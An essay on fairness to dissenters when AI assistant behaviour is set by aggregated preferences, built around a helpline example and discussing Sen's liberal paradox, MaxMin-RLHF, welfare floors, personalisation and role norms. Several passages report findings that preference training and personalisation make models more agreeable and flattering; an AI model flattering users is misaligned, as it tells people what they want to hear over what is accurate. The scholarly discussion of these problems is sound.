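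In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls are poorly grounded because they do not respond to a real demand for legitimacy, and that wider participation would duplicate institutions that already govern AI. He also argues that participation takes time and money, which leads to injustices of its own, and that participants may overlook moral problems. He would rather make the existing administrative bodies more democratic.

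His point about existing institutions is strong in the dissenter's case. A legislature or professional regulator could decide whether advice services may give verdicts on assisted dying, after a public debate and with a way to change the decision later. A thousand people ranking chatbot answers could inform that decision but hardly replace it. The point is weaker where the law leaves a matter to companies, as it usually does with the opinions an assistant may express, because then there is no public decision to follow.

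In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to aggregated preferences as a target, however fairly a developer collects them. They want every AI system to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, even where people's ratings reward flattery. On their view, no majority could authorise an assistant to give callers false medical information. They would let people's preferences govern style and a wide range of legitimate trade-offs between values. But if A and B are both accurate and honest, the choice between them is presumably one of those trade-offs, so their view would not settle the dispute between the sixty and the forty.

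### Signs that a claim of public authority is unfounded

Developers rarely claim outright that the public has authorised their product. They are more likely to say that it reflects people's values, or that thousands of people helped shape it. Such a claim is suspect if any of the following is true.

- The developer calls its participants representative without naming the population they represent, or screened them for agreement with its own staff.
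- It presents rankings of sample answers as support for a rule that the participants never read.
- It gives an overall rate of agreement but no figures for the most disputed subjects.
- It publishes the suggestions it adopted but not those it rejected, or gives no reasons for rejecting them.
- The participants never learned what the developer did with their answers, and have no way to raise the matter again.
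- It credits the public when people praise the assistant, but says that the views are only those of its annotators when people complain.
- It would have kept A even if most of the participants had preferred B.

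## What can be done for people who disagree with the aggregate

Even if the developer stops claiming that the public chose answer A, it still has to decide what the assistant tells callers, and some people will dislike whatever it decides. It could keep some choices out of the vote, give extra weight to people who would otherwise lose, give different people different answers, or make it easier to switch to another system. Some of these remedies would get the dissenter answer B, while others would only limit what the majority can do to her.

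### Choices that nobody else gets to make

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. A person should be free to sleep on her back even if most people want her to sleep on her belly. Sen proved that giving people even a little freedom to decide such things alone can conflict with Arrow's unanimity condition.

His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a controversial book. Stanford's textbook chapter on aggregation ranks the outcomes like this:

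| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd thinks it would do Prude good.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers that nobody does, so society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
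2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by unanimity society does too.
4. These rankings form a cycle. Whichever outcome society picks, it has to override Prude's choice, Lewd's choice or a preference they share.

The cycle would disappear if either cared only about his own reading, because they would no longer agree on step 3. But people often care about what others read, and Stanford's chapter lists many such preferences about AI, from not wanting strangers to see bomb-making instructions to wanting to protect people from harmful choices. The website Mapping Ignorance reports a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can remain even when people understand and describe the same events differently.

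Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights remove some options before any collective choice begins, rather than ranking outcomes. Prude uses his right by not reading the book and Lewd uses his by reading it, so no collective choice remains. Both would have preferred Prude to read it, but a shared preference gives society no power over either of them. This fits Nozick's wider complaint that welfare economists consider only who ends up with what. Sen's three outcomes, for example, describe who reads the book but not whether he chose to.

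According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thought that people have natural rights before any social contract, and that these constrain groups and institutions as well as individuals. If so, a vote could not create or cancel them. Ungureanu argues that Nozick's answer to Sen is inconsistent with his own theory of natural rights, and offers a revised version.

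Allan Gibbard kept unanimity and weakened the rights instead. Karni explains in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that Gibbard made the rights alienable, so that a person can give them up. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better by waiving his right, so Gibbard's rule treats it as waived, and Prude reads the book. This outcome satisfies both unanimity and Lewd's right. But the rule derives the waiver from Prude's rankings and nobody asks him, so he might reasonably say that he never gave up anything. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* also weakens rights to make them compatible with unanimity, but by its own account its solutions have deficiencies.

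In the advice service, it is hard to say whose choice deserves protection. The advice affects the caller most, so the service could let each caller ask for a verdict or for both sides. The dissenter has a narrower claim, that she should not have to present a moral view she rejects as her own. The service could respect that claim by letting her pass such calls to a colleague.

Nozick's approach is the better model here, because a developer that inferred waivers from people's rankings could take away a choice while claiming they had given it up. But it works only if people agree on what the rights are. Someone who thinks a verdict could push a vulnerable caller towards death will not accept that hearing it is a private matter.

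### People who always lose

Most people can accept losing a vote if they expect to win others. Suppose the developer holds ten votes among 100 people, and each splits 60 to 40. If the sides are random each time, a person has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all ten. But if the same sixty people always agree, the other forty lose every time, even though their votes count as much as anyone else's.

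The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2021 that such a minority has a complaint about equality, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Democracy requires people to have equal power over their common decisions.
2. What a person can achieve by voting depends on how many others are disposed to vote with her, as well as on her own vote.
3. Members of a group that is always outnumbered therefore have less power than members of the majority, even if everyone has one vote.
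4. So arrangements that protect such a group from the majority, such as federalism, can make a democracy more equal.

A critic could object to step 2 that someone who gets her way because others happen to agree with her is lucky, not powerful. That seems right about a single vote, but a person who can rely on 59 allies year after year can make plans and ignore her opponents, which looks a lot like power.

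The dissenter cannot yet complain of being in a persistent minority, because she has lost only one vote. To find out whether she is in one, the developer would have to follow the same people across many questions. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that a user may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If each of these split 60 to 40 independently, about 6 per cent of users would lose on all three, compared with 40 per cent if all three followed the same cultural divide.

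If the developer found a persistent minority, it could let that group decide some of the questions, preferably the ones its members care about most. But losing repeatedly does not entitle people to everything they want. For example, a group that always loses because it wants the assistant to insult another group has no claim to win occasionally.

### Training that protects the worst-served group

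Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. The developer assumes that the annotators belong to a few groups with different preferences and starts with a guess about who belongs to which. It fits a reward model to each group, moves each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts her choices, and repeats these steps until the groups settle. It then trains the language model to maximise

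*min E[r_g(x, y)]*,

where *r_g* is group *g*'s reward model and the minimum is over all the groups, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group is currently worst served.

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method raised win rates for minority groups by more than 33 per cent compared with ordinary RLHF, without making the majority worse off. But in one of their tests, the larger group wanted positive film reviews and the smaller group wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. An assistant cannot satisfy both groups in the same response if one wants it to give a verdict and the other wants it not to.

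Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each of the sixty gains 1 unit from A instead of B, each of the forty loses 3, and each person's less preferred answer scores 0. If the assistant gives A with probability *q*, each of the sixty gets *q* on average and each of the forty gets *3(1 − q)*. The lower of these two scores is highest when they are equal, at *q* = 0.75. The forty care three times as much but get their answer only a quarter of the time, because each B gives them 3 units, so they need fewer of them to match the sixty's score.

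That result also depends on an arbitrary choice. A reward model predicts choices from the gaps between scores, so adding one point to every score for the forty changes none of its predictions. But it would make the forty look better served, and the method would then give A every time. A developer using the method has to decide what counts as zero for each group, and should explain that decision.

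In the same year, Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues proposed a variation that minimises the largest *regret*, meaning the gap between what a group gets and the most it could have had. Adding a constant to a group's scores does not change this gap. In the example, regret is *1 − q* for the sixty and *3q* for the forty, so the assistant gives A only 25 per cent of the time. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues use no separate reward model and give more weight during training to groups whose preferences the language model fits badly. All three methods aim to protect the worst-off group, but the first two give the dissenter very different results.

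Neither calculation uses the number sixty, so the answers would be the same if 99 people preferred A and one preferred B, with the same stakes. This is good if the one person would suffer badly, but bad if she is just unusual. The developer also influences the result by choosing how many groups to look for, since averaging may hide the views of a dissenter who differs from the other 39.

### Taking account of how much each person is affected

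Instead of sorting people into groups, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate how a model's answers affect each individual. They compare the model with one that picks between two answers at random. A person's welfare from the model is

*U = E[d · (p − ½)]*,

where *d* is how strongly she prefers the first answer to the second, *p* is the probability that the model gives the first answer, and the average is over the questions people ask. If she prefers the first answer by 2 units and the model always gives it, that question contributes 1 unit. If the model always gives the other answer, it contributes −1.

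A developer could simply maximise total welfare, but it can also add limits, such as a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall.

| | Strength of preference for verdicts | Strength of preference for an informal tone |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the sixty | 3 | 1 |
| Each of the forty | −1 | −1 |

Verdicts in an informal tone produce the highest total. Over the two questions, each of the sixty gets 2 units and each of the forty gets −1, so the total is 80. If nobody is allowed to do worse than with random answers, the best permitted assistant gives verdicts in a formal tone. Each of the sixty then gets 1 unit and each of the forty gets 0, so the total falls to 60. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor works like giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, counting each of the forty slightly more than one and a half times would produce the same choices.

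With only one question, the two groups have nothing to trade. If the sixty and the forty want opposite answers and nobody may do worse than they would with random answers, the assistant has to give each answer half the time, however many people are on each side.

The researchers also consider how much people are willing to give up for others, which they call public spirit and measure by a number *γ* between 0 and 1. A person accepts a loss if *(1 − γ)* times her loss is no more than *γ* times the average gain. If the choice between A and B changes each person's welfare by 1 unit, switching from random answers to A lowers a dissenter's welfare by 0.5 and raises average welfare by 0.1. She would accept this only if she gave the average gain at least five times as much weight as her own loss.

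Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to four sets of human choices, about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and AI answers. In the AI set, which had 2,387 annotators, RLHF and maximising total welfare each left some annotators worse off than random answers would. A floor on individual welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

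The same calculation can also work against those people. The researchers describe a limit on how much worse off one person's participation may make everyone else, which reduces the weight of anyone who exceeds it. This limit might take away influence that the floor gives a dissenter with unusual views. A developer that says it considers how much people are affected should therefore say which limit it uses.

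It should also explain how it measured the strength of people's preferences. The researchers inferred this strength from people's choices, assuming that each person's preference is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In their results, "harm" means satisfying a person's inferred preferences less than random answers would, which for some annotators may mean only that they disliked the style.

### Different answers for different people

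Gârbacea would avoid much of this by training models to learn each user's preferences. One of her examples resembles the dispute between A and B. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everybody.

Personalisation can work by putting a user's past conversations in the prompt, adjusting a small part of the model for each user, or dividing the reward into a shared part and a personal one. In a 2025 method by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, a user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all users share:

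*r_u(x, y) = λ₁r₁(x, y) + λ₂r₂(x, y) + … + λₖrₖ(x, y)*.

The system estimates the weights *λ* from about ten of a new user's responses. People preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers in 67 per cent of comparisons. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline or email subject line in a particular person's style. These results are good evidence that systems can learn people's tastes, but neither tests whether personalisation helps people who disagree about morality.

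Personalisation is one form of pluralistic alignment, which tries to preserve differences between people's values instead of averaging them. Kazeev and Phan describe three versions from earlier research that each treat dissenters differently.

- **Overton pluralism** presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer. On assisted dying, that is more or less answer B. It would please the dissenter, but it is no compromise between her and the sixty, who have already said they prefer a verdict.
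- **Distributional pluralism** matches the proportions in the population, so the assistant gives A in 60 per cent of calls and B in 40 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can produce the same expected results as picking a person at random for each question and answering as that person would. But two callers in the same situation may get different treatment for no reason that either could accept.
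- **Steerable pluralism** lets someone choose the perspective. The dissenter gets B if she is allowed to do the choosing.

Gârbacea says that personalisation can help users with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. That is true if people care only about their own answers. But an adviser's personalised assistant also affects the advice service's callers, and some of the sixty voted because of what they wanted other people to hear. Yijiang River Dong and colleagues compared eight personalisation methods in 2025 and found that personalisation could reduce a model's safety by up to 20 per cent. Gârbacea acknowledges risks and would keep the same safety limits for everyone. Somebody would still have to set those limits, and some people might still disagree with them, though about fewer things.

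A personalised assistant may also tell people what they want to hear. Shomik Jain and colleagues tested models in 2025 using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, and found that giving a model information about the user tended to make it more agreeable. The increase was largest when the model had a summary of the user's profile. Kazeev and Phan distinguish changing how an assistant presents an answer from changing the answer itself. An assistant can explain a medicine's risks differently to a nurse and to a worried parent, but the risks are the same. This line is harder to draw on assisted dying, because the sixty and the forty disagree about whether the answer should include a verdict.

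### A floor that majorities cannot lower

Kazeev and Phan's own proposal makes competence the goal and treats accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. A developer may not trade these for popularity, or even for better results. For example, an assistant may not exaggerate a patient's chance of recovery, even if that would make the patient more likely to take their medicine. It may still choose its emphasis carefully, as an honest doctor would. If it cannot help a user without breaking a constraint, it should decline.

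The constraints can conflict with one another. European law sometimes requires search engines to leave out information about a person. Kazeev and Phan would have an assistant obey such laws as narrowly as possible and, if that is legal, tell users that something is missing. If a law requires the assistant to state something false, they think it should stay silent instead if the law permits that, and otherwise the developer has to obey or leave the market.

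The floor would give the dissenter some protection. Even if the sixty liked A because it sounded certain, the assistant could not present a contested moral view as settled, because that would be dishonest. If A depended on a false claim about palliative care, the assistant would have to reject it, whatever the vote. In a country where encouraging suicide is a crime, the requirement to be lawful might also rule out some verdicts. But a version of A could be both honest and lawful, and the dissenter might object to it just as much.

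Kazeev and Phan argue that the floor expresses what people want when they reflect on the AI they would like. People say they want accuracy and honesty, even though they often reward flattery in the moment. This may well be true of most people, but the argument bases the floor's authority on idealised preferences. A person who would, on reflection, prefer to be told a kind lie when she is dying is not bound by what others would want.

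Accuracy and honesty have a better defence. An adviser has a reason not to give a caller the wrong dose, whatever anybody prefers, because the caller could be harmed. That reason applies to a dissenter too, but it does not justify every rule a developer might put in the floor. Lawfulness has the weakest defence of the four, because people can reasonably reject a particular law. Kazeev and Phan accept that some laws are unjust, and mainly defend the predictable and impartial application of rules. That is a strong reason not to help someone bribe an official, but it does little to show that a law about assisted dying is right.

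### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each system's role, instead of setting one standard for humanity. The question for the advice service would then be what someone in this job should tell a caller, rather than which answer people prefer. A person might enjoy strong opinions in a newspaper and still think a helpline adviser should keep hers to herself.

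This could help the dissenter, since she knows more about the job than most of the hundred voters. The service could bring together advisers, callers, doctors and people who have lost relatives, and ask them what norms advisers should follow. They might agree that an adviser should never volunteer a verdict but may give one if a caller asks twice, an option that neither of the original answers offered.

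Role norms most clearly bind people who have taken on the role. Someone who becomes a nurse accepts duties that her neighbours don't have, and the dissenter may have accepted similar duties when she became an adviser. Accepting them is a form of consent, so it covers only what she could reasonably have expected the job to involve. If the service introduced verdicts years after hiring her, her original consent would not cover them.

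For everyone else, the norms depend on the agreement. If every participant must agree, both the dissenter and any supporter of A have a veto, and the outcome may depend on what happens while they argue. A service that already gives A can wait much longer than the dissenter can. If the participants vote instead, she may lose as before. Kazeev and Phan object that people who reject honesty or lawfulness might negotiate norms that reject them too. Minimum standards would prevent that, but the participants would be negotiating within limits they had no part in setting.

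### Whether users can find a different system

A private user who dislikes an assistant's answers can try another assistant. This helps only if the other assistant behaves differently, she can find out that it does, and switching is not too difficult or expensive. Several recent studies give reason to doubt that other assistants do behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues found that leading models' answers vary substantially less than people's preferences. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. The answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The same year, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A user who switches models may therefore get the same mistake again.

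None of this proves that assistants treat assisted dying alike. Metaphors and test questions are very different from moral advice, and developers have different policies on controversial subjects and have released many new models since 2025. The advice service could check by asking each available assistant the question twenty times, in different words, and counting how many answers contain a verdict. It might not need to switch assistants, since businesses can often change an assistant's defaults with their own instructions.

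The dissenter can't do either without her employer's permission. If the service allowed a second assistant for advisers who wanted one, she could use B while her colleagues continued with A. If the forty left altogether, however, they would lose their say in later surveys of the developer's users. If thirty of them stopped using the developer's assistant, the next survey would find 60 people for A and 10 for B, and the developer could report that support for A had risen from 60 to 86 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind.

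### What each remedy gives the dissenter

The table assumes that A leaves each of the sixty 1 unit better off than B would, and each of the forty 3 units worse off, and that training has exactly the intended effect.

| What the developer or service does | How often callers hear A | What the dissenter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority | Always | Nothing |
| Matches the proportions in the vote | 60% | B in some calls, at random |
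| Protects the worst-served group by its score | 75%, if each side's worse answer scores 0 | B in a quarter of calls |
| Minimises the largest regret | 25% | B in three quarters of calls |
| Makes nobody worse off than random answers would | 50% | B in half of calls |
| Lets each caller choose | Whenever callers ask for it | No need to give a verdict to anyone who does not want one |
| Lets each adviser choose | Never from her | B in all her calls |
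| Adopts a floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Any frequency, if A respects the floor | No false or overconfident verdicts |
| Negotiates norms for the role | Depends on the agreement | A say in the rule, and a veto if everyone must agree |
| Allows a second assistant | Depends on which assistant the adviser uses | B, if the other assistant gives it |

The four methods that use chance give her some of what she wants, but they work badly for a helpline. On some days she would still have to read out a verdict she rejects, and on others a caller who wanted a verdict would not get one. Letting each adviser choose solves her problem but is bad for callers, because whether they hear a verdict would depend on who answers.

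The service could do better by letting callers choose whether to hear a verdict and letting the dissenter transfer those who want one. Callers would get the kind of answer they asked for, and she would never have to give A. This would cause little difficulty if enough of her colleagues were willing to take the calls. It would still disappoint any of the sixty who wanted every caller to hear a verdict, and any of the forty who wanted nobody to. But they would be objecting to what other people may hear, and they would need a better reason for that than their own preference.
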